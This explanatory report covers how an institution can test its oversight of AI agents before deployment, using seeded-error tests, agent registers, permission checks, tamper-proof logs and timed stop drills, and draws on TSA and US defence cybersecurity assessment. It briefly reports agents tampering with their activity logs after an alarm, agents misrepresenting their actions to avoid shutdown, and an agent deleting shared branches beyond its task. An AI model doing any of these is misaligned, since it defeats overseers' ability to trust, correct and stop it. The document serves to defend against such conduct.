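An assessor could do this calculation in an afternoon with a timed sample of cases, and identify some unworkable plans before testing any reviewers.

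### Planting errors and counting catches

In a seeded-error test, an examiner plants known mistakes among an agent's outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded-error test with one planted mistake per person.

At the benefits agency, the examiner would take old claims whose correct outcome is known and alter the agent's proposed action in some of them, for example by counting a child's disability payment as the parent's income. The examiner would then mix the altered cases with correct ones in the reviewers' queue, and block the altered actions so that none could affect a real claimant.

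The examiner records whether the reviewer stopped each planted action and whether they could say what was wrong with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on locating and defining errors, which people must do before they can react to them effectively. The examiner must also count the correct actions that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake. A separate timed exercise, the stop drill, tests whether the office can then halt the agent.

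The number of planted errors depends on how much the agency wants to show. If reviewers catch a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all *n* planted ones is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For a perfect score to show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%:

*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

For a catch rate of 90%, ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) is about 28.4, so the test needs 29 planted errors. If the reviewers miss one, the test needs considerably more. The last two columns of the table assume that planted errors make up 1% of the queue and that the six reviewers get through 450 cases a day.

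| Catch rate to show | Errors needed, none missed | Errors needed, one missed | Cases in the queue, none missed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 | about 6 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 | about 13 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 | about 66 |

A result with more misses is still useful to the assessor. Suppose an office catches 41 of 50 planted errors, or 82%. An office with a true rate of 70% would catch 41 or more about 4% of the time, so the result supports a claim of only roughly 70%.

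The formula assumes that reviewers have the same chance of catching each planted error, and that catching one does not affect their chance of catching the next. In practice, some kinds of error are harder to catch than others. If all 59 planted errors were wrong income figures, an office could catch every one even if its reviewers never notice when two claimants with the same name are mixed up. To show a 95% catch rate separately for five kinds of error, the examiner would need to plant 295 errors, 59 of each kind, and the reviewers would have to catch them all.

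The calculation also applies only to the team as a whole. If six reviewers share the 59 errors, each sees about ten, which is too few to certify anyone individually. The examiner has to set the number of errors in advance, because an office that restarts the test after every miss will eventually catch every error in one run.

### Rare errors, alert reviewers and realistic mistakes

A test of reviewers is easier than the job if mistakes are more common in the test. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images become much less accurate when the target is rare. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*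 found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Reading a benefit claim differs from searching an image, so these figures may not carry over. Still, reviewers might catch 93% of mistakes in a readiness test where half the cases contain one, then only 70% at work, where mistakes are rarer. Planting errors at a realistic rate avoids this problem but makes the test longer, especially for better agents. If serious mistakes occur in one case in a thousand, a test with 59 planted errors needs 59,000 cases, which would take the six reviewers 131 working days. Few agencies would wait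 that long before launch, so most would have to plant errors at a higher rate and treat the result as an upper limit on the share of mistakes reviewers would catch at work.

Evidence is mixed on whether planting errors as a permanent practice keeps reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce searchers' tendency to miss rare targets, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted targets, called catch trials, did not improve detection over having two readers. An agency with money for only one of these might do better to hire a second reviewer for its riskiest cases.

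People who know they are being tested may also try harder. For staff who care about the outcome, an announced test will therefore probably overstate how well they do in routine work, which makes a failure more informative than a pass. Even so, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and still missed most of the dangerous commands.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did well when a check failed visibly, so an examiner who plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate how well reviewers catch real ones. An agent's real mistakes can look like sensible work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a project's code), and the agent also tried to delete those on the shared server.

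Some mistakes never show in the final result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agents as they work. For example, the benefits agent might write to a claimant at an old address, get no reply, and close the claim. The record would correctly show a request, a missed deadline and a closure, so a reviewer would have to check the address on the letter to catch the mistake.

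The best errors to plant in a test of reviewers are the agent's own mistakes during a trial and past decisions that the agency had to reverse on appeal. An examiner still cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, so passing the test is little evidence that reviewers would catch one.

### What airports learned from unannounced tests

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags at about 440 airports, has tested its officers in two ways for years. Its web page *Covert Testing* describes software that adds images of bombs and bomb parts to X-rays of real carry-on bags, at random and at any time of day. In its covert tests, people posing as passengers try to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint.

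The inserted images allow frequent testing at little cost. But *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that airports had submitted incomplete results for every year from 2009 to 2014. The TSA later analysed several months of data and concluded that the images worked well for keeping officers vigilant but were of little use in designing their training.

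Covert tests can also mislead if the people being tested find out about them. In 2015 the TSA determined that earlier results from one of its programmes were unreliable and had probably overstated officers' performance. It then began to compare tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by outsiders. GAO (2019) found that in all three six-month periods it examined, checkpoint officers detected more items in the tests run by local staff, by more than the TSA's allowed margin. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the TSA's standard.

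GAO's auditors saw how checkpoint officers might have known they were being tested without anyone cheating. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some items were easier to find than others.

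The actual detection rates are classified. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats a claim by an unnamed source, quoted by ABC News, that officers failed about 80% of the covert tests run by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The figure is second-hand, but members of Congress did call the findings "disturbing".

The TSA's own inspection office redesigned its tests in 2016, and a benefits agency could copy much of the redesign. Inspectors choose airports at random and don't tell the local director until just before they start. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word spreads. They decide before testing which results to exclude, such as those of officers who have already faced the same item, and they report confidence intervals with the detection rates. One set of tests involved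 280 attempts to get explosive devices in carry-on bags past checkpoints.

An outside examiner could plant errors in the queues of all six of the agency's reviewers on the same morning, after telling only the agency's director. The errors would need the same format and reference numbers as ordinary cases, or reviewers would recognize them as tests. Each error should also appear only once, since reviewers talk to each other.

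By law, a US airport officer who fails a covert test of a screening function may not perform that function again until they complete remedial training. If the benefits agency adopted the same rule, it would have to include the lost hours in its staffing calculation. It would also need to find out why the reviewer missed the error, which the TSA has found difficult. GAO watched testers assign each failure to one of three causes: lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or failure to give a procedure enough importance. The testers tended to choose the same cause by default, after ruling out the other two.

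Fully unannounced testing is hard to arrange before deployment. The examiner can hide which cases contain planted errors and what kind they are, but the reviewers know they are working in a trial and that no claimant will lose money if they miss an error. The agency could get conditional approval based on the trial, with a limit on how many payments the agent may change. An outside examiner would then repeat the test without warning in the first weeks of live work, before the limit is lifted.

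## Testing whether the institution can see, limit and stop its agents

A reviewer who catches a wrong payment can reject it. But if an agent is making the same mistake in hundreds of cases that nobody reviews, the agency has to find out which agent is responsible, what it can access and what it has already done. Someone then has to stop the agent, correct the payments and tell the claimants. Before launch, the agency can document how it would do this, and an assessor can test the documented procedures using invented claims.

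### A complete register of agents

The assessor can start by reading a register of the institution's agents. Each entry should give the agent's purpose, the accounts it uses, the systems it can reach and a named owner. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends regularly comparing such a register with the agents actually running. It also recommends refusing access to any agent not on the register.

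To test the register, the assessor has to start from the agency's systems, because checking register entries can't reveal agents that nobody registered. The assessor should ask for every account and key that software used to reach claim data in the past month, then look for the matching entries. If 40 agents are running and four are unregistered, a random sample of ten running agents would miss all four about 30% of the time. With so few agents, the assessor should check all 40.

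Even that check misses an agent that works through an employee's own login. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Many of these tools only answer questions, but a caseworker who lets one fill in forms has added an agent that nobody has listed. The assessor would have to look at network traffic and talk to caseworkers, who are more likely to admit using these tools if they don't expect punishment.

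An agent can also be on the register without anyone looking after it. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff without engineering training built in a major aerospace company's legal department. When asked how the company would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody could answer. An assessor can put the same questions to each owner on the register, and may find that some of them changed jobs months ago.

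### Permissions tied to a task

The document for permissions is a table of what each agent may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and requires a named approver for actions with serious consequences. The table might permit the benefits agent to read claims and request documents, require an officer's approval before it reduces a payment, and prohibit it from changing a claimant's bank details.

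The assessor tests the table by trying to change an invented claimant's bank details from the agent's account. The payment system should reject the change. If the change goes through, only the agent's instructions were keeping it away from bank details. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns organisations not to rely on instructions alone, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The assessor should also have a junior employee ask the agent to do something the employee isn't allowed to do directly, because an agent with wide permissions can let staff get around their own limits.

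Permissions get harder to follow when agents call on one another. The World Economic Forum's rule is that an agent working at another agent's request may use only the permissions that both of them hold. Suppose an intake agent may read claims and send letters, while a payment agent may read claims and change payments. The permissions for a joint task are

{read, send} ∩ {read, change} = {read}.

If the intake agent asks the payment agent to change a payment, the system should refuse, even though the payment agent could normally make the change.

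An agency can pass these tests at launch and fail them a year later. In a hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen one. But if the agency renews credentials automatically, the agent keeps any permissions it should never have had.

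### Records the agent cannot alter

The software around the agent should write the log, and the agent's account should not have permission to change it. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. An agency can usually show a logging policy and a sample log, but the assessor can also test this restriction in minutes by logging in with the agent's account and trying to delete a test entry.

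ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) gives a reason for this testing. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents, some responded to an alarm by editing their earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute had disabled safeguards that public versions of the models would have and let the agents use the open internet, so everyday users are less likely to see such behaviour.

A log that the agent cannot alter may still be of little use. The assessor should pick one payment change and ask staff to work out from the records what started it, which documents the agent used, who approved it and what the claimant received. Staff may struggle because agents' logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. When several agents share a task, each log may cover only part of it. An attacker who acts through the agent's account also leaves entries that look legitimate.

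Some of the agent's tools may act outside the system that the agency monitors. The assessor can find actions missing from the agent's log by comparing it with the payment system's records for the same day. If the payment system has 1,440 changes from the agent and the log has 1,431, the agency needs to explain the other nine. The NCSC also advises keeping logs of access and network traffic alongside the agent's transcripts.

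### A working way to stop the agent

The instructions for stopping an agent can fit on a single page with a phone number, but they should cover more than closing the agent's program. Turner reports that the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which may also require cutting network access and the agent's connection to the underlying model. Otherwise, letters the agent prepared earlier may still go out after a screen shows that it has stopped.

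The person named on the page may also be asleep or lack the authority to act. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security software company, told Professional Security that someone has to be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting", and asked who would do so at 2am. His company stands to gain from such worries, but an assessor can test whether someone is available and able to act by phoning the number at that hour.

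An institution should be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, so telling the agent to stop is not enough. The institution needs controls outside the agent and staff who have used them before, and a stop drill tests both.

### Handling incidents

An incident plan should specify what counts as an incident, who investigates it, and who tells claimants and regulators, and by when. Many offices will already have a plan for cyberattacks, but it may have no procedure for an agent that gets 200 payments wrong while acting within its permissions. Earlier NCSC guidance, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, tells organisations to ensure their plans also cover an agent's failures, misuse and loss of control.

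The assessor can test the plan by having three invented complaints phoned in on the same morning, each from a claimant whose payments have dropped for no clear reason. Two days later, the assessor checks whether anybody connected the complaints, opened an incident and looked for other affected claimants. If the agency has had incidents in a trial, the assessor can also pick a closed one and check that the promised fix is in place.

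An incident log may be empty because there were no incidents or because staff did not report them. The assessor can compare the log with complaints and decisions that the agency reversed during the same period. If officers reversed thirty of the agent's decisions without opening an incident, the incident plan is not working.

The plan also has to cover suppliers. Beacon, whose software more than 1,000 charities and other organisations use to manage their contacts, told customers of a breach in August 2026. ICAEW reports that Beacon's website listed two security certifications, ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus. Beacon said it probably could not identify exactly what data the intruder had accessed, and advised customers to assume all of it had been downloaded. No AI agent was involved, but a benefits agency whose vendor could not identify what was taken would likewise need to know what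 data the vendor held and whom to tell.

### A stop drill, step by step

In a stop drill, an assessor times staff as they halt an agent and deal with its unfinished actions. Before launch, the drill runs in a copy of the payment system with invented claimants. Only the director and one technician, who can end the exercise if something goes wrong, know about it in advance.

1. Without warning, the assessor introduces a fault that makes the agent cut payments it should leave alone.
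2. Somebody at the agency notices. An automatic alert counts only when a person has read it and understood that there is a problem.
3. Someone with the authority to do so orders a halt.
4. Technical staff withdraw the agent's credentials, end any open sessions and cut its connections to the payment system and the model. The assessor tries the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.
5. Staff find every action that the agent started but did not finish, such as letters waiting to go out and payment changes scheduled for that night. They cancel, hold or complete each one.
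6. Staff restore the correct payments, draft notices to the affected claimants and handle new claims by hand. A named person decides when the agent may restart and with which permissions.

The assessor records four moments: the agent's first wrong action (*t₀*), the moment a person recognises the problem (*t₁*), the order to halt (*t₂*), and the moment after which none of the agent's actions can take effect, including those in a queue (*t₃*). These give three times:

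- time to detect = *t₁* − *t₀*
- time to decide = *t₂* − *t₁*
- time to stop = *t₃* − *t₂*

If wrong actions take effect at a steady rate of *w* per minute, the total is *w* × (*t₃* − *t₀*).

Suppose the benefits agency's agent changes one payment a minute, day and night, and the drill begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The fault causes the agent to wrongly cut every payment it changes.

| Time | Event | Minutes since first wrong cut |
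|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The agent makes its first wrong cut | 0 |
| 19:30 | The monitoring system sends an alert | 90 |
| 20:10 | The duty officer reads the alert and sees the problem | 130 |
| 21:00 | A manager answers the phone and orders a halt | 180 |
| 21:10 | A technician closes the agent's program | 190 |
| 21:40 | The technician withdraws the last credential and freezes the queue | 220 |

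The time to detect is 130 minutes, the time to decide is 50 and the time to stop is 40. The agent makes 220 wrong cuts, 30 of which come from the queue after the technician has closed the program. If correcting each payment and writing to the claimant takes ten minutes, staff need nearly 37 hours to deal with all 220.

The breakdown helps the agency choose what to fix. Sending alerts straight to the duty officer's phone could save up to 40 minutes, and letting the duty officer order a halt could save most of the 50 minutes spent finding a manager. A limit in the payment system might help even more. If it blocked more than 60 cuts a night without approval, the drill would end with 60 wrong cuts, however long the staff took. With no such limit and no weekend cover, the agent could run until nine on Monday morning and make 3,780 wrong cuts. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run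 experiments in office hours at first, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

The agency can use the same arithmetic to set a pass mark. If it decides to tolerate at most 60 wrong cuts in one incident, and the agent makes one cut a minute, the three times must add up to no more than 60 minutes. An agent ten times as fast would leave the office six minutes, too little time for phone calls, so the agency would need an automatic halt or a tighter limit.

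Faster halts can harm claimants, who wait for their money while the agent is down. A duty officer with the power to stop the agent may also do so when nothing is wrong. The assessor can test for this with a harmless surprise, such as a genuine rule change that lowers many payments at once, and see whether the officer checks before halting the agent. In another version of the drill, the manager responsible for the service could object to the halt. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to decide beforehand what happens when the people responsible for operations disagree with those responsible for risk.

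A single drill mostly tests the people on duty that evening, so the assessor should repeat it on other shifts. As with planted errors, staff who expect a test may be more alert than usual.

### Detection and notice in the Medicare portal case

A real incident can go undetected for far longer than a fault in a drill. In a 2026 case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June. The AI company OpenAI discovered it in August, 44 to 74 days later depending on the date. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery and 84 days after the access.

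The two intervals show that delays in detection and notification can add up, so an incident plan needs a separate deadline for each. They also show that an institution with extensive technical expertise can take weeks to detect an incident.

The three dates are a poor guide to how long a typical deploying institution would take. OpenAI develops AI models, whereas the benefits agency would watch one agent in its own payment system with far fewer specialists, so the agency could be faster or slower. One case cannot give an average, particularly since incidents caught within an hour rarely become news and undiscovered ones never do. The dates also don't separate the time to decide from the time to stop.

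### The authorization profile

Several organisations have published ways to set out these capacities before launch. The most detailed is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the World Economic Forum developed with the consultancy Capgemini. It is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow, so an agency that used the same agent for housing and food benefits would need two. The profile has seven sections:

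- the agent's purpose, limits and owner;
- the workflow, systems and data around it;
- what it may do, and who approves actions with serious consequences;
- the controls that enforce those limits;
- the test evidence needed for release or for wider permissions;
- monitoring, incidents and changes;
- sign-offs and dates for review.

An organisation completes the profile in three phases: design, preparation and live operation. It must meet set criteria before moving to the next phase. Before going live, for example, it must have tested pausing the agent, revoking its access and reversing its changes, all in the environment where the agent will run. It must also have practised escalating a problem from one person to another under realistic conditions.

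These criteria would be useful to an assessor, but the profile is still a proposal. The World Economic Forum based it on workshops, interviews and working-group meetings, and calls it an early contribution towards a standard. The criteria require an organisation to be able to pause its agent "without delay" but don't set a time limit. The organisation's own staff decide whether it has met each criterion, so a completed profile is a self-declaration unless an outsider checks it.

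### The readiness contract

Levy and Berger propose something narrower for agents that employees build themselves. Their "readiness contract" is a list of conditions that software can check repeatedly, and has nothing to do with a legal contract. Their example, an agent that extracts information from technical documents, has five observable conditions:

1. The agent can reach its source documents and their index.
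2. Typical queries return current and relevant material.
3. The agent's tools run and return the expected fields.
4. The output has the required structure and contains every mandatory field.
5. The agent has a valid owner and a route for escalating problems.

For the benefits agent, the source documents would include the current benefit rates. If an update moved the rates file and the agent kept using last year's rates, the first two conditions could reveal the problem before a claimant complained. The checks run on a schedule and after changes, such as a model update.

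Levy and Berger tried the idea with a prototype auditor built on a language model. They created six scenarios, such as a missing source document or an agent with no valid owner, and wrote down the expected finding for each before running the auditor. It reached the expected decision in all six. It found the agent not ready in four scenarios and reported that the evidence was insufficient to decide in the other two.

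This was a very small feasibility test. Levy and Berger did not measure how many real failures the auditor would find, how often it would raise a false alarm or how quickly an office would recover. They also acknowledge that the same model changes and tool failures could affect both the auditor and the agents it checks. The five conditions are also limited as a basis for certification, because four of them concern whether the agent is working. An agent could meet all five while making wrong cuts that nobody had the authority to stop.

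The auditor's "unknown" result is worth copying, because an assessor who cannot see an agent's permissions should not assume that they are fine. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) applies a similar rule in a readiness score for agents, where missing evidence blocks release. The score also shows why an assessor should not simply average the five capacities. It combines four dimensions with a geometric mean, which weak results lower more than they lower an ordinary average. With scores of 90, 90, 90 and 20, the ordinary average is 72.5 and the geometric mean is about 62. An agent could still score 62 despite a critical failure, so Bousetouane adds conditions that block release whatever the score. For the benefits agency, an obvious one would be an inability to stop the agent. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the score, and his validation covers how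 agents fail in tests, not how well institutions respond.

### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published its advice in a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the post. The post is for organisations of all sizes, including public bodies, that build the environments agents run in.

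The NCSC asks organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. They should then write down what the agent may and may not do, and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what it can reach. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any human user's. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends real-time monitoring and named people responsible for the agent's activity.

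An assessor could make most use of the advice on network access, which has four levels, from the lowest, where the agent can connect to anything, to the highest, where it has no outside connection and uses a model that runs locally. A benefits agency could state which level it has reached, and the assessor could check by trying to connect from inside the sandbox to a site the agent should not reach. The highest level would be impractical for an agent that emails claimants, so the agency might instead allow a short list of connections and block the rest.

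The advice draws on the NCSC's own research and experiments with agents, but it is not a certification scheme, so an organisation that follows it gets no outside confirmation. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a product that enforces similar controls. The gateway checks an agent's identity and permissions and blocks unauthorised actions before they happen. The security company NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about it using an NCSC method. According to FIOR, NCC Group found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. If the benefits agency installed the gateway, its assessor could rely on NCC Group's report for part of the check on permissions. The assessor would still have to test whether the agency had set the right permissions, registered all its agents and given someone on the night shift the authority to halt them.

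## Self-declaration before a contract: cybersecurity in US defence supply

US defence suppliers have long judged for themselves whether they meet cybersecurity requirements, an arrangement that most AI rules now use. They must protect sensitive government information on their own computers, and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has largely relied on them to report whether they do. The department spent six years building a programme of outside checks, then suspended the main part in July 2026, about four months before it was due to start. Although none of this concerns AI agents, the department has used or planned first-, second- and third-party assessment for much the same requirements, so the case helps to separate the effect of the requirements from the effect of who checks them.

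### One list of requirements, several assessors

The department buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). A company's cybersecurity obligations depend on the information it holds. A firm that mows the lawns at a base may have only federal contract information, which is contract details the government does not intend to publish. A machine shop that makes aircraft parts may receive controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as engineering drawings that government rules require it to safeguard even though they are unclassified.

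Companies with CUI must meet 110 security requirements set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in SP 800-171. These cover, for example, who can open a file and how the company responds to an intrusion. The department began writing the requirements into its contracts years before it had a programme to check compliance. In 2019 its inspector general reported that companies did not consistently implement them. That was a good reason to start checking, but the finding doesn't show how many companies failed, or whether they lied or misread a requirement.

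The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies complained that the first version was complex and expensive, so in 2021 the department reduced the number of certification levels from five to three. It finalised the rule establishing the revised programme in October 2024.

| Level | Information held | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
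| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| 2, certified | Defence-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside organisation | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | The department's own assessment centre | Every three years |

The assessment at Level 3 is second-party, even though a public authority carries it out, because the department is the customer.

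At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements, so even a certified company's compliance is partly self-declared. If the machine shop passed its assessment in January and changed its email system in March, almost three years could go by before an outsider looked at the new system.

A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorises and accredits the outside assessors, under a contract that costs the department nothing. An assessment organisation must pass a Level 2 assessment by the department's own assessors before it may certify anyone. A lead assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. If a company disputes its result and the assessment organisation does not settle the matter, the Cyber AB decides the appeal.

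These rules are strict about competence but weaker on independence, because the company pays the organisation that assesses it. That puts CMMC on the third of Ghanem and Al-Bander's four steps. Researchers have tested in experiments how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty.

A company needs the required cybersecurity status before it can win a contract. The office that wants the goods decides which level the work requires, and the contracting officer states that level in the tender. According to the National Law Review, the contracting officer checks each bidder's status in a government database before awarding the contract. At Level 2, a company can hold conditional rather than final status.

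The department planned to phase in the requirements over three years. Self-assessments became a contract requirement on 10 November 2025. Certification by outside organisations was to follow on 10 November 2026, Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and full coverage of contracts in November 2028.

### What a false declaration can cost

False self-declarations in defence supply can carry a legal penalty. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A company may violate the Act if it bills for work under a contract that requires certain security controls when it knows it lacks them. The Department of Justice has pursued such cases under a dedicated initiative since 2021.

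A contractor can be liable for falsely certifying its cybersecurity even if no breach follows. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* draws this lesson from recent settlements in which MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a later, larger settlement fits the same pattern.

On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced that two affiliated companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls this the largest settlement under the initiative so far. The contracts were for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations concern claims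 for payment between January 2018 and October 2024. From February 2023 the companies allegedly kept engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required security standard. For much of the period they allegedly had no up-to-date security plans, which describe a company's systems and how each one meets the requirements. The government also alleged that the companies were missing controls and plans for closing known gaps, and that they failed to carry out assessments or submit them accurately.

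The companies settled these allegations, so they are weaker evidence than a court's findings. Still, several concern things an outside assessor would ask for at the start. An assessor who requested the security plans in 2019 and received none would have known that something was wrong. Instead, the government heard similar allegations from a whistleblower who sued on its behalf, and the settlement came almost nine years after the first of the disputed claims.

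How far the Act deters false declarations depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company saves an amount *S* by declaring controls it does not have, faces a probability *q* of detection, and would then pay a penalty *P*, it expects to lose by lying only when

*q* × *P* > *S*.

Suppose the saving is $200,000 and the penalty is $4.6 million, the amount of MORSE Corp's settlement. The chance of detection then has to exceed about 4.3% to deter a false declaration. A tiny firm would probably face a much smaller penalty, so deterring it would require a higher chance of detection. This calculation leaves out the risk of losing contracts and directors' reluctance to lie, both of which make a false declaration less likely. It also assumes that the company knows its declaration is false. If a company sincerely overrates its own security, the threat of a lawsuit will not correct its mistake.

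Many contractors may sincerely overrate their own security. Kovacs (2026) reports on two surveys of defence contractors whose common theme is the article's title, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*. The surveys come from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell security or compliance products and so gain when contractors doubt their own readiness.

### The suspension of July 2026

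On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the phase that would have brought in outside assessors. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). She told reporters that small firms and newcomers were giving up on defence contracts because of compliance costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timelines (MeriTalk). She based her claims about costs partly on reports from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that speaks for small firms (Air University, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

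National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) reports that, under the memorandum, offices may still require self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 but may not require certification by an outside organisation or a Level 3 assessment by the department. Offices must remove those two requirements from tenders already issued, and from existing contracts at the next convenient modification. A further memo on 3 September told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirements and keep the self-assessments.

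The 110 requirements did not change. MeriTalk reports that the department also said it would continue to carry out selected assessments itself, so a company that declares falsely still runs some risk of being assessed. But the contracting officer is in a worse position before an award than they would have been. Two bidders may both report that they meet all 110 requirements when only one has paid to do so, and the other can offer a lower price.

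Along with the suspension, the department sent industry a list of questions, including whether self-assessments improve cybersecurity in practice (Holland & Knight, 2026). It asked this on the same day it made self-assessment the only form of assessment its offices could require. Officials also declined to rule out cancelling CMMC, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), which left companies unsure whether to keep paying for preparation.

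Ramish and Prince, two lawyers who advise government contractors, argue that the change may increase companies' legal risk. If the Department of Justice investigates a company that has no outside certificate, it will scrutinize the company's own statements more closely. Careful companies might therefore hire an outside assessor voluntarily, though careless ones are unlikely to.

### What the money pays for

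With the 2021 revision, the department published estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for an assessment, depending on the type. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told Congress on 18 November 2026 that his company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for Level 2, or nearly $40,000 per person, MeriTalk reports.

The two figures measure different things. Lattie's quote covered preparation, the outside assessor and any fixes the company needed to pass. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly divides a small firm's costs into the assessment, the evidence for it and the repair of any gaps. A hypothetical $200,000 bill might consist of $60,000 for the assessor, $50,000 for gathering evidence and $90,000 for new software and equipment. The suspension would save the firm the $60,000 and perhaps some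 of the $50,000, since the evidence for a self-assessment can be less polished. The firm would still have to spend the $90,000, because its contracts already required those controls.

Much of the argument about CMMC is over whether to count that last sum as a cost of certification. Supporters of outside assessment can say it never was one. A small firm can reply that nobody made it spend the money until an assessor was about to arrive, so it can fairly record the spending as a cost of CMMC. But in saying so, the firm admits that it had not been meeting its contract.

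Responses to the department's questions seem to support the first view, at least partly. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays a Federal News Network investigation, published on 26 October, that covered internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some complained about the price of outside assessments, but most of the other expenses on the list would remain without those assessments.

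The hearing on 18 November, before a House subcommittee on small business, was mostly about that uncertainty. Officials and large contractors mark information as CUI inconsistently, and a supplier who can't tell which pages of a package are sensitive may have to secure all of them, along with every system they pass through. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, described how the cost also falls on her company's suppliers. Her company sends parts out for specialised work such as heat treatment, and the suppliers who do that work need the drawings. Nobody can black out the sensitive information in a drawing without removing details needed to make the part. If the suppliers can't meet the requirements, her company may lose them.

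The witnesses wanted accurate marking at the source, help with assessment costs, and secure online workspaces where a small firm could use sensitive files without storing them. Giddens also asked for a way for subcontractors to ask the government questions and get answers by a set deadline. Lattie said the answer was "not to lower the bar". These proposals would make certification cheaper by applying it to fewer firms and systems, regardless of who does the assessing.

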